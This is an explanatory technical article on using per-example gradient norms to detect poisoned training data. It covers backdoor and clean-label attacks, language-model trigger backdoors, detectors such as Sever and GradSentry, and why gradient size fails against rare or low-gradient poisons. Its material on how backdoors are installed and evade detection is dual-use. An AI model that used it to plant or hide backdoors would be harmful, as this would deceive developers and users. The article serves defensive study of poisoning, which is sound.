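# Per-example gradient norms as a signal of poisoned training data

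## What is a per-example gradient, and why might a poisoned one stand out?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. These examples are called poisons. Training data often come from the public web or outside contractors, and there is too much for anyone to read, so defenders look for automatic ways to detect poisons. One family of methods uses per-example gradients. A per-example gradient is the derivative of the model's loss on one training example with respect to the model's parameters, and it determines how that example changes the model. These methods rely on a poison's gradient being unusually large or pointing in an unusual direction.

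### How one example changes a model

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on a given example. The derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the parameters. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the parameters a small distance against the gradient, over and over. In practice each step uses a batch of m examples and averages their gradients:

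θ_new = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₘ) / m

Here θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and g₁ to gₘ for the per-example gradients. In a batch of 100, each example moves the parameters by its gradient times a hundredth of the learning rate.

*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who cannot touch the model, its parameters or the training procedure. The attacker can choose only the poisons, how many to add, and whether to add them at the start of training or when the owner later updates a finished model. The attacker can therefore influence training only through the poisons' own terms in the gradient sum. Poisons also affect the later gradients of clean examples, since those depend on the current parameters, but only by changing the parameters first.

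The norm of a gradient is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives for every parameter (Goodfellow, 2015, *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their sizes. In a batch, an example whose gradient has ten times the usual norm contributes as much to the batch's summed gradient as ten ordinary examples whose gradients all point in its direction. Two gradients with equal norms and a cosine similarity of −1 cancel exactly.

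### What the attacker is after

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks mainly by their aim. Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy. An early attack of this kind padded spam emails with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them began to block real messages.

Targeted poisoning changes a model's output on one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. For example, someone who wants a particular email to get past a spam filter could add several near-copies of it to the training data, all labeled "not spam".

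A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned training examples and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger. The first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a single class, so the model assigned any image with the patch to that class. Language models can be backdoored too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The models then wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

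A clean-label poison has a label that looks correct to a human checker. Because this category is defined by how the poison looks, it overlaps with the other kinds. For example, an attacker can take a photograph of a fish labeled "fish" and adjust its pixels slightly until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of one particular dog photograph. A model that trains on the altered fish may then classify that dog as a fish. NIST regards this as a realistic threat because attackers often control the examples but not the labels. Anyone can submit a file to a malware database, for instance, but antivirus signatures or some other outside process will label it.

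### The gradient at the last layer

Most classifiers end in the same way, and for that final step the per-example gradient has a simple exact form. The earlier layers turn the input into a feature vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a weight matrix W, which has one row per class, to give a score for each class: s = Wh. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k),

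and the cross-entropy loss for an example with label y is

L = −log p_y = −s_y + log Σ_k exp(s_k).

The derivative of the loss with respect to the score of class c has two parts. The first term of the loss contributes −1 if c is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exponentials, which is p_c. Over all classes, the derivative is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in the position of the label and 0 elsewhere. The vector p − e_y is the prediction error, the model's probabilities minus the answer in the training data. *Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) contains this proof of the derivative line by line.

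One step is left. The weight in row c and column j affects the loss only through the score s_c, and that score changes by h_j for each unit of change in the weight. By the chain rule, the derivative for this weight is (p_c − 1) h_j in the row of the labelled class and p_c h_j in every other row. The whole last-layer gradient is therefore the matrix

(p − e_y) hᵀ.

Its squared norm is the sum of the squares of all its entries, and that sum splits into a product, so

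‖(p − e_y) hᵀ‖ = ‖p − e_y‖ × ‖h‖.

The per-example gradient norm is the length of the prediction error times the length of the feature vector. Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, derives this for a softmax classifier that works directly on its inputs, and Goodfellow gives the same product for every linear layer inside a network.

Suppose there are two classes and the feature vector has length 10. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99, the prediction error is (−0.01, 0.01), which has length about 0.014, and the gradient norm is about 0.14. If the model gives the labelled class a probability of only 0.10, the error is (−0.90, 0.90), which has length about 1.27, and the norm is about 12.7. The second example therefore moves the last layer ninety times as far as the first. Its norm is also close to the maximum for this feature vector, about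 14.1, because the length of the error cannot exceed √2. The loss has no upper bound.

The cosine similarity of two last-layer gradients also factors, into the cosine similarity of their prediction errors times that of their feature vectors. With two classes, the errors of two examples with different labels always point in opposite directions. So an image and a copy of it with the label flipped have last-layer gradients with a cosine similarity of exactly −1, whatever their norms.

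*Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2018) proves that the norm of the full per-example gradient is at most a constant times the norm of the error at the last layer. A small error therefore guarantees a fairly small gradient, but an example with a large error can still have a small gradient. The paper also argues that most of the variation in gradient norm comes from this error, because common methods of initialising and normalising networks even out the activations across examples. *BERT on a Data Diet* (2022) makes the stronger claim that the error's norm approximately equals the full gradient norm, but this requires the gradients of the different class scores to be perpendicular to one another and equal in size across examples.

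The same formula applies to language models, which make a separate prediction at each token, with the vocabulary as the set of classes. The gradient of a whole training text is usually the average of its token gradients, so a short malicious passage in a long ordinary answer can produce large errors at a few tokens and still leave the text with an unremarkable gradient norm.

### Two reasons to expect a large gradient

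The first reason a poisoned example's gradient may stand out is that its label conflicts with what the model has learned. Suppose a model has learned to recognise dresses and coats, and an attacker adds a dress with a small white square in the corner and the label "coat". The model gives "coat" a low probability, so the prediction error is large, which makes the gradient norm large too. Flipping the label without adding the square has the same effect.

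The argument assumes that the model has learned the clean pattern but not yet the poison. With the two-class numbers above, and features of length 10 in every case, the norms would be as follows.

| State of the model | Clean example | Poison with a conflicting label |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, probability 0.50 for either class | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Has learned the clean pattern only | 0.14 | 12.7 |
| Has also learned the poison | 0.14 | 0.14 |

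The signal appears in the middle row. Katharopoulos and Fleuret note that all examples have roughly equal gradient norms in the first iterations of training, which is the top row. When Hong and colleagues retrained a network on backdoor poisons, the early gap in gradient size shrank, which resembles the move from the middle row to the bottom one. A defender who computes gradients only at the end of training may therefore miss the signal. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Sever* that outliers that resemble one another often have a lower loss than the real data once a model has trained on both. Clean-label poisons may not stand out either. The altered fish still looks like a fish to the model and its label agrees with the prediction, so its last-layer gradient may be as small as any other fish's.

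The second reason is leverage. Attackers usually control a small share of the training set, and a few examples that must move the model far would seem to need large gradients. Some algebra makes this precise. Let a share ε of the training set be poisons, with average gradient P, and let C be the average gradient of the clean examples. When training has settled, the average over the whole set is zero:

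ε P + (1 − ε) C = 0, so ‖P‖ = ((1 − ε) / ε) × ‖C‖.

An attacker may want to hold the model at a point where it does badly on clean data, as in indiscriminate poisoning. The average clean gradient is not zero at such a point, so with 1% poisons, the average poison gradient must be 99 times as long to cancel it.

Despite the factor of 99, poisons can have gradients of ordinary size, because C is the length of an average and clean gradients largely cancel one another. If every clean gradient has norm 1 but their directions vary so much that the average has length 0.01, the poisons need an average of length 0.99, which they can reach with gradients of norm 1. But their gradients have to add up instead of cancelling. This is the intuition behind Sever, a method for removing outliers from training data. Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that for outliers to have a large effect on the learned parameters,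 their gradients should be large and should also point systematically in one direction.

The leverage argument also assumes that training on clean data counteracts the poison. This is true of indiscriminate poisoning but may hardly be true of backdoor attacks, because clean examples do not contain the trigger and so supply little gradient against the behaviour attached to it. Many small steps can then have the same effect as a few large ones. Experiments by Souly and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a gibberish backdoor at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If clean data strongly counteracted the backdoor, the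 larger models should have needed more poison. Clean data did have some effect in a related experiment, where further clean training slowly wore away a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. These results concern numbers of documents, not gradient norms, so they bear on the leverage argument only indirectly, but they do weaken the idea that rare poisoned examples must have unusually large gradients.

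### From a signal to a detector

Every detector of this kind first scores each training example. The simplest score is the gradient norm. Others use the gradient's direction or its internal structure. Sever scores each example by how far its gradient extends along the direction in which the gradients vary most. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes the gradient of a language model's output layer for each example and scores the example by how evenly that gradient spreads over its principal directions.

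The timing of the scoring matters for the reason given in the table. Sever trains on all the data, scores the examples at the learned parameters, removes some of the highest scorers, and repeats until nothing more needs removing. GradSentry scores the examples before fine-tuning begins, when the model has general knowledge but has not yet seen the poisons.

GradSentry then sets a threshold by plotting the distribution of scores, looking for two peaks and cutting at the lowest point between them. If there are no clear peaks, it uses a fixed value. Defenders most often drop the examples above the threshold, but they can also keep them and reduce their weight. Clipping does this without singling out any example as a poison, by scaling down every per-example gradient whose norm exceeds a set limit. A person can also inspect the flagged examples, which is the least drastic option but takes the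 most labour.

Three measures describe how well the detector and the attack work. Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues measured the percentage of outputs that switched to German when the trigger was present.

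A detector's recall and false positive rate don't mean much separately, because a detector can catch more poisons by flagging more clean examples. *RPP* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, compares many detectors on the BadNets attack. SCALE-UP caught 100% of the poisons but also flagged 19.3% of the clean examples, while ABL caught 86.4% of the poisons and flagged only 3.9% of the clean examples.

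Because poisons are rare, even a modest false positive rate flags many clean examples. In a training set of 50,000 examples with 500 poisons, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 450 poisons and 2,475 clean examples, so more than five in six of the flagged examples are clean. In a million documents with 250 poisons, a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 10,000 clean documents.

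High recall also doesn't guarantee that the attack fails. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work and 250 were enough. A detector that removed 60% of 250 poisons would have left 100 and probably stopped the attack, while one that removed 90% of 2,500 would have left 250. Studies that report recall ought therefore to retrain the model on the filtered data and report the attack success rate as well, next to the rate with no defence. Indiscriminate poisoning has no single attempt that succeeds or fails, so Hong and colleagues instead use the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy the model loses to poisoning divided by the accuracy of a model trained on clean data.

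## Do poisoned examples have larger gradients than clean ones?

The claim that poisoned examples have significantly larger gradient norms than clean ones comes from Hong and colleagues, who trained models on poisoned data and compared the averaged gradient of the poisons with that of the clean examples. The averaged poison gradient was often larger, especially early in training. But an averaged gradient can be large because the individual gradients are large or because they point in similar directions. The result therefore doesn't show that a single poisoned example usually has a larger gradient than a single clean one, which is what a detector needs.

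### The original experiments

Hong and colleagues used FashionMNIST, a dataset of 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing in ten classes, and made two kinds of poison.

For the first kind, they paired 100 dress images with coat images, laid the coat over the dress at a chosen strength, and kept the label "dress". At a strength of 0.1 the result is still plainly a dress, while at 1.0 it is a coat with the wrong label. Training on these blended images counteracts what the model learns from the clean ones.

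For the other kind, they copied 1% of the training images, from any class, put a white square in the top-left corner of each copy, and labelled all the copies "coat". The square ranged from a single pixel to 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. Clean images don't contain the square, so a model can learn to associate it with "coat" without unlearning anything.

They then ran three experiments:

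- They trained a linear classifier from scratch on 10,800 clean dresses and coats plus the 100 blended images, for 40 epochs (passes through the data).
- They trained a network with two hidden layers on all of clean FashionMNIST, then re-trained it for 20 epochs with the same 100 blended images added.
- They re-trained that clean network for 20 epochs with the patched images added instead.

In every epoch, the study divided the norm of the average poison gradient by the norm of the average clean gradient. With blended images, this ratio was above 1 in both experiments, and it was higher in re-training than in training from scratch. Stronger blending made the ratio steadier and, in re-training, also larger. With patched images, the ratio was high in the early epochs of re-training and close to zero by the end.

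### Why the ratio depends on when training starts

In the two-class example from the previous section, poisoned and clean examples have equal gradient norms in an untrained model, but the poisoned norm is about 90 times the clean norm in a model that has learned the clean pattern. Re-training starts from such a model, and Hong and colleagues give this as the reason the ratio is higher in re-training.

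The ratio is also large because it compares average gradients. Training on clean data ends near a point where the clean gradients sum to roughly zero. When re-training begins, the clean average therefore has a very small norm, even if some clean images that the network never learned to classify still have large gradients. Dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio for almost any group of new examples.

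The patched images start with high gradient norms because their labels conflict with what the network has learned. The norms fall quickly because the square is easy to learn, since it always appears in the same place with the same label.

A ratio near zero means that the average gradient of the patched images is far shorter than that of the clean ones, probably because the clean set still contains difficult cases, such as shirts that look like coats. If the two averages were equally long, the ratio would be 1. A defender who computed gradients at that point and removed the images with the largest ones would probably have removed mostly clean images.

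### Averaging the norms or averaging the gradients

Hong and colleagues describe the averaged gradient as an estimate of an individual one. Later in the paper they state the finding as one about individual gradients: the norm of a poison's gradient is larger, on average, than the norm of a clean one. These are two different quantities:

average of norms = (‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ + … + ‖gₙ‖) / n

norm of the average = ‖(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n‖

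The average of the per-example gradient norms measures how large the individual gradients are, whereas the norm of the average gradient also depends on how closely their directions align. Suppose a batch has 90 clean examples and 10 poisons, and every gradient has norm 1. If the clean gradients are mutually perpendicular and the poison gradients are identical, the average norm is 1 for both groups, but the norm of the average gradient is about 0.11 for the clean examples and 1 for the poisons.

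If 10 poisoned examples have identical gradients of norm 1 and 90 clean examples have mutually perpendicular gradients of norm 1, the average norm is 1 in both groups, so their ratio is 1. Averaging the gradients before taking the norm gives a different ratio. The average of the poisoned gradients still has norm 1. The clean gradients sum to a vector of norm √90, or about 9.49, by Pythagoras' theorem, so their average has norm 9.49 / 90, or about 0.105. The ratio is then 1 / 0.105, or about 9.5.

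A detector that scored these examples by gradient norm would give all 100 the same score, despite the seemingly large ratio of 9.5. Clipping every gradient to a norm of 1 would also have no effect.

The 9.5 reflects the poisons' combined effect on the model. Their gradients sum to a vector of length 10 and the clean examples' gradients to one of length 9.49, so a tenth of the batch moves the model slightly further than the rest. This happens because the poisons' gradients point in similar directions, which a detector can find only by comparing directions.

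More generally, suppose a group has n gradients of equal norm r, and the cosine similarity between two different members is c on average. Then the norm of their average is

r × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c).

For a large group whose gradients are somewhat aligned, this is close to r × √c. If the gradients of poisoned examples have an average cosine similarity of 0.25 with one another and those of clean examples have 0.01, the ratio is √(0.25 / 0.01) = 5, even though every gradient has the same norm. Poisoned examples that share a trigger and a label may well have more similar gradients than clean images from ten classes, so the ratio will probably be above 1 even when the individual norms are the same.

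The ratio can also understate the size of the poisons' gradients. If ten poisons each have a gradient norm of 5, and five of the gradients point exactly opposite to the other five, their average is zero and so is the ratio. A detector based on per-example norms would have caught all ten.

### Where the published numbers come from

Hong and colleagues give three average ratios for ordinary training with no defence. Two come from indiscriminate attacks on the linear dress-and-coat classifier, with 4,320 poisons added to the 10,800 clean images. One attack flips labels at random. The other, from Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), computes poisons meant to damage accuracy as much as possible, and here it produced 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 copies of two dress images.

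The third ratio comes from a targeted attack by Shafahi and colleagues (2018), the same kind that produced the altered fish in the previous section. The attack uses one clean-label poison during re-training, here on Purchase-100, a dataset of customers' purchase records in 100 classes.

| Attack | Poisons | Clean examples | Poisons that the model classified as labelled | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
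| Random label flips | 4,320 | 10,800 | Under 30% | 2.527 |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | 4,320 | 10,800 | Over 90% | 2.497 |
| One-shot targeted | 1 | 10,000 | Not given | 7.46 |

The two indiscriminate attacks are very different, yet their ratios are almost equal. The balance from the previous section explains why. In a settled model, with P and C again standing for the average poison and clean gradients,

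4,320 × P + 10,800 × C = 0, so ‖P‖ / ‖C‖ = 10,800 / 4,320 = 2.5.

Hong and colleagues don't make this connection, but the measured values are within about 1% of 2.5, which would be a strange coincidence if the connection were wrong. The match is also good evidence that they compared norms of averages, since averages of individual norms need not have this proportion. When they trained with clipping, which alters the terms in the sum, the two ratios moved apart, to 2.221 and 3.645.

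So these two numbers reflect how many poisons there were and contain almost no information about what the poisons were like. The same ratio would appear without any attack. If 15,120 clean images were split at random into groups of 4,320 and 10,800, and a linear classifier were trained on all of them until it converged, the smaller group's average gradient would be 2.5 times as long as the larger group's.

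The balance holds only once training has converged. The re-training experiment with patched images used about 100 clean images for every poison, so the ratio would have been about 100 at convergence. The measured ratio instead fell towards zero, which suggests that the clean images were still changing the network's weights when re-training ended.

The accuracy figures from the two indiscriminate attacks come closer to measuring individual examples. With two classes, the prediction error is longer than 0.71 when the model disagrees with an example's label and shorter when it agrees. During training with random label flips, the classifier agreed with the labels of more than 80% of the clean images and fewer than 30% of the flipped ones. Flagging every image where it disagreed with the label would have had a recall above 70% and a false positive rate below 20%. The flipped images are ordinary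 dresses and coats, so their feature vectors are about as long as those of clean images. Most poisons in this attack therefore probably had larger gradients than most clean examples.

The attack by Steinhardt and colleagues gave the opposite result. The classifier's predictions matched the labels of more than 90% of the poisons but fewer than 80% of the clean images. The same rule would have caught fewer than 10% of the poisons while flagging over 20% of the clean images, which is worse than choosing at random. The poisons' prediction errors were mostly small, though their gradients could still be large if the chosen images had unusually long feature vectors. The ratio was about 2.5 in both attacks, but gradient size would have helped a defender against one and may well have misled a defender against the other.

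The 7.46 ratio for the targeted attack has a different weakness. It compares the gradient of a single poison with an average over thousands of clean records, whose gradients partly cancel. Almost any single record's gradient would look large next to such an average. If a batch held 100 gradients of equal norm in perpendicular directions, each would be about ten times as long as the average of the other 99. Real gradients aren't perpendicular, so the ratio for an ordinary clean record would be lower than ten, but the paper doesn't report it, so we can't tell whether 7.46 is unusual. The ratio also comes from a single target on which the attack succeeded, and attacks of this kind on the linear Purchase-100 model succeeded for only 34 of 73 targets.

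### What the paper inferred

In a table of published poisoning attacks, Hong and colleagues rate the difference in gradient magnitude as "high" for nine attacks on support vector machines, linear models and deep networks. They predicted these ratings by reasoning that indiscriminate attacks create the same conflict as the blended dresses, and that targeted attacks combine such conflicts with new features like the white square, so both should produce similar gradients. They ran only two of the nine attacks themselves, those of Steinhardt and Shafahi, so the ratings for the other seven are reasonable hypotheses.

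Hong and colleagues also set no threshold on the norm and report no per-example recall or false positive rate, because they were not trying to build a detector. They argue that removing suspicious examples is a brittle defence, since poisons can closely resemble clean data, and they propose limiting the gradients instead.

Answering this question means recording the gradient norm of every example at a stated point in training and comparing the distributions for poisoned and clean examples. One common summary is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poison has a larger norm than a randomly chosen clean example, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the norm does no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the example with 90 clean gradients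 and 10 identical poisons, the AUC is 0.5 even though the ratio of averages is 9.5.

### Later measurements on image classifiers

The broadest follow-up is *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. It recorded gradients during training at several poisoning ratios. At every ratio, the poisoned images had much larger gradient norms than the clean ones, and the gap was largest in the early epochs. Both the size and the timing of the gap agree with Hong and colleagues' results.

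It may also share their averaging problem. The January 2024 version of *BackdoorBench* calls the quantity the norm of the average gradient, while the July 2024 version describes it as average gradient norms. Another result in the benchmark fits the January wording better. The poisoned images had a much higher gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when the gradients of different examples agree, and by the formula above, agreement alone can increase the norm of the average gradient.

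The loss on poisoned images also fell faster than the loss on clean ones in most attacks, with BadNets as an exception. A low loss goes with a small prediction error, so poisons with a lower loss than clean images probably don't have much larger individual gradients, unless their feature vectors are much longer. The simpler explanation is that the poisons' gradients are individually small but point in similar directions, so their average has a large norm.

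The January version adds that the norm for poisoned images was smaller when there were more of them. More poisons make the backdoor easier to learn, which would shrink their gradients. The average gradient of a larger group also has a smaller norm when the individual gradients partly cancel. *BackdoorBench* reports that with only 0.1% poisons, the poisoned gradients were large but their combined effect on the model was weak because there were so few of them.

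*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports much larger numbers, but they compare gradients in two branches of a network rather than gradients of poisoned and clean images. The experiments used an image classifier with an added shortcut branch, meant to capture what the model learns from a backdoor, and tracked gradients from initialisation to the sixth epoch under eight attacks. For poisoned images, the gradient in the shortcut branch grew to more than 20 times that in the main branch under BadNets and more than 1,000 times under two clean-label attacks. For clean images, the ratio stayed at about 1.

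These figures compare two parts of the network on the same images, so they do not mean that a poison's gradient is 1,000 times as large as a clean example's. They do support the idea that poisons have similar gradients, since the researchers attribute the growth to the shortcut branch amplifying the poisons' consistent gradients while ignoring the clean images' diverse ones.

One exception to this pattern comes from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which studied targeted clean-label poisons made by gradient matching. This method alters images so that their combined gradient imitates that of the attacker's goal. The poisons that made the attack work had gradients that were very different from one another after a few epochs. Removing the examples with the highest loss took out more clean images than poisons, though high loss is only a rough stand-in for a large gradient. The reasons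 why some poisons have small gradients need separate treatment.

### Larger models

Three recent studies compute per-example gradients for language models with billions of parameters, but none compares the gradient norms of poisoned and clean examples.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, come closest to measuring gradient size. They scored each example in two ordinary instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, by its self-influence on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Self-influence estimates how much a training step on an example lowers the loss on that example. They define it as the squared gradient norm, so it ranks examples exactly as the norm does.

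The datasets contained no planted poisons, and Guan and colleagues had removed openly harmful entries by keyword. Over 90% of the 100 highest-scoring examples had very short answers. A likely reason is the averaging effect again, now within a single text, because a short answer has fewer token gradients to cancel one another. If token gradients had equal norms and perpendicular directions, a one-token answer would have ten times the gradient norm of a 100-token answer. On such data, a norm threshold would mostly flag short, harmless answers, whatever poisons were present.

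Examples with large gradients still changed the model a great deal. Guan and colleagues added a term favouring longer answers to the score, picked the top 100 examples from Dolly and fine-tuned the model on them alone. The model's answers to harmful requests then averaged 3.71 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, against 1.21 after fine-tuning on 100 random examples. For Alpaca, the figures were 3.47 and 1.13. An attacker could therefore poison a model with ordinary examples chosen for their gradients and length. This is evidence that gradient size is related to an example's effect on the model, but not that it shows whether an attacker wrote the example.

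Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry, the detector described in the previous section, on planted backdoors in seven models of roughly 6 to 9 billion parameters. Their score deliberately removes the gradient's size by dividing out its total strength, so multiplying a gradient by ten leaves the score unchanged. Poisoned examples scored higher than clean ones on all seven models. This is evidence that backdoors in language models affect the shape of the gradient, but it doesn't show whether poisoned examples have larger gradients.

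The most recent result concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how well each example's gradient aligned with the gradients of harmful answers that the fine-tuned model had produced. The AUC for separating insecure from secure code was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. Per-example measurements like this on large models are missing for gradient norms, but the study tested alignment with a known harmful behaviour. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal has no such behaviour to compare against, so gradient norms would be more useful to that defender if they proved reliable.

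## Why does gradient size alone misjudge some examples?

Gradient size mostly measures how badly the model currently fits an example. A detector that flags the examples with the largest gradients will therefore flag many clean examples that are hard to predict. It will also miss poisons that the model has already learned, because their prediction errors are small.

### Clean examples with large gradients

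Much of the evidence on clean data comes from research on pruning, which means shrinking a dataset without losing accuracy. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, defined an example's GraNd score as its gradient norm at a chosen point in training, averaged over training runs with different random starting parameters. They wanted to keep the examples with the highest scores, whereas a poison detector would discard them.

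Paul and colleagues justified the score with a short proof. One training step lowers the loss on any other example, with gradient g*, by about the learning rate η times the dot product of g* with the sum of the batch's gradients. Deleting one example with gradient g removes the term η × (g* · g). Because a dot product equals the cosine similarity of two gradients times both norms, the size of that term is at most η × ‖g*‖ × ‖g‖. An example with a small gradient can therefore do little in a single step. A large gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect, as Paul and colleagues point out, because large gradients can cancel one another. The proof also covers only one step, and a poisoned example usually takes part in many.

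"Deep Learning on a Data Diet" mostly uses EL2N, a score that takes less computation than the full gradient norm. EL2N is the expected length of the prediction error and leaves out the rest of the gradient. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and the scores were computed a few epochs into training and averaged over ten runs. New networks trained on only the higher-scoring half of the images were as accurate as networks trained on all of them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, dropping about a quarter of the images, those with the lowest scores, reduced accuracy by at most 1%. A detector that deletes the examples with the largest gradients would start with the high-scoring images, from which the classifier learns most.

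Paul and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 images by score and trained networks on a window containing 40% of them, sliding it from the lowest scores towards the highest. Accuracy rose as the window moved up, then fell when it took in the highest-scoring images. The best window left out about the top 500 images, or 1% of the dataset. These images tended to be unrepresentative of their class, to have odd angles or backgrounds, or to have wrong labels. When the researchers gave 10% of the images random labels, the best window left out more of the highest-scoring images.

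Large gradients help find bad labels, and a defender who deletes the 1% of examples with the largest gradients may lose no accuracy on a benchmark like CIFAR-10. But Paul and colleagues warn against deleting examples with large gradients without a validation set to check the result. An odd-looking image may be the only training example of a rare group that will appear again when the model is used. A model that memorises the image will do better on that group, so deleting it can lower accuracy there even if average accuracy barely changes.

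It also matters when in training a defender computes the norm. The original version of the paper reported that GraNd worked even before training began. When Kirsch tried to reproduce this on CIFAR-10, GraNd scores from untrained networks selected images no better than chance. The original result came from a software bug that loaded the latest checkpoint instead of the one at step zero, so the "untrained" scores belonged to trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper. Kirsch's scores from 20 epochs into a 200-epoch run worked about as well as EL2N.

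Kirsch also found that the norm in an untrained network closely follows the length of the input. The last-layer formula suggests why. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so the prediction error has length √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²), or about 0.95, for every image. The norm therefore varies only with the length of the vector that this error multiplies. A defender who ranked images by their gradient norms in an untrained network would largely be ranking them by the size of their pixel values.

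### Self-influence and wrong labels

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested gradient size as a detector more directly. They introduced TracIn, an influence estimate that adds up how much each use of a training example lowered the loss on a chosen test input. If the test input is the training example itself, TracIn gives the example's self-influence. With checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training), this is

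self-influence(z) = Σ_t η_t × ‖g_t(z)‖²

where the sum runs over the checkpoints t, and g_t(z) is the gradient of example z at checkpoint t. Guan and colleagues' squared norm is the same quantity at a single checkpoint.

Pruthi and colleagues trained a model on correct CIFAR-10 labels, then mislabelled 10% of the training images, giving each the wrong label that this model rated most likely. They trained a network on the altered data and ranked all the images by self-influence in the last layer. The top fifth of this ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for each of two other influence methods.

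The top fifth is 10,000 images. A little over 4,000 of these had wrong labels, and the other nearly 6,000 were correctly labelled images that were hard for the network to classify. Recall was just over 80% at a false positive rate of about 13%, which would be useful if people were available to check the flagged images. The mislabelled images were also close to ideal targets for a norm-based detector, because their labels directly contradicted what the network learned from the clean images.

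The ranking also depends on which checkpoints go into it. The 30th checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and the 150th ranked more trucks there, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Pruthi and colleagues advise against using checkpoints saved after training has converged, when gradients are tiny. By the end of this experiment, the network matched 99.6% of the altered training labels, so it had memorised nearly all of the wrong ones.

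High self-influence also appears in data with no planted errors. When Pruthi and colleagues trained a model to predict Californian house prices, the examples with high self-influence came from densely populated areas, where memorising individual cases was reasonable.

### What rarity does to a detector

Pruthi and colleagues altered one label in ten. Attackers usually supply a much smaller share of the data, which lowers a detector's precision, the share of flagged examples that are poisons. If a share ε of the data is poisoned,

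precision = recall × ε / (recall × ε + false positive rate × (1 − ε))

In the earlier example of 500 poisons among 50,000 examples, 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate give a precision of about 15%. Reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require a false positive rate of 0.9%. With the rates from the label experiment, the detector would flag about 400 poisons and about 6,500 clean examples.

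Poisoned documents can make up far less than 1% of a language model's training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, were enough for an attack at every model size they tested. If clean documents were equally long, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would give the following counts.

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
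|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Approximate number of documents | 7 million | 155 million |
| Poisons flagged, of 250 | 225 | 225 |
| Clean documents flagged | 360,000 | 7.7 million |

For the larger model, about 34,000 clean documents would be flagged for every poisoned one, too many for any team to read. A precision of 50% would require a false positive rate of about 0.00015%.

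Deleting the flagged documents without reading them is more realistic. This would remove 5% of the data at either size and, with 90% recall on backdoor documents, leave 25 poisons, well under the 100 that failed to install the backdoor. If the detector flagged clean documents at random, a model developer could perhaps accept that loss. But a detector based on gradient size would delete the hardest and most unusual 5%. Nobody has shown that gradient norms reach 90% recall on backdoor documents in models of this kind.

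The rarity of poisons is also a problem in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisons, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. At a false positive rate of 5%, flagged clean examples would grow from 50 to 5,000 while the number of poisons needed stayed about the same. Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisons.

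### Poisons with small gradients

Hong and colleagues' ratio of average gradients fell towards zero as a network learned a patch backdoor in re-training, but averaging may have affected that result because gradients in a group can cancel. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) avoided this problem in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* by comparing medians of individual gradient norms.

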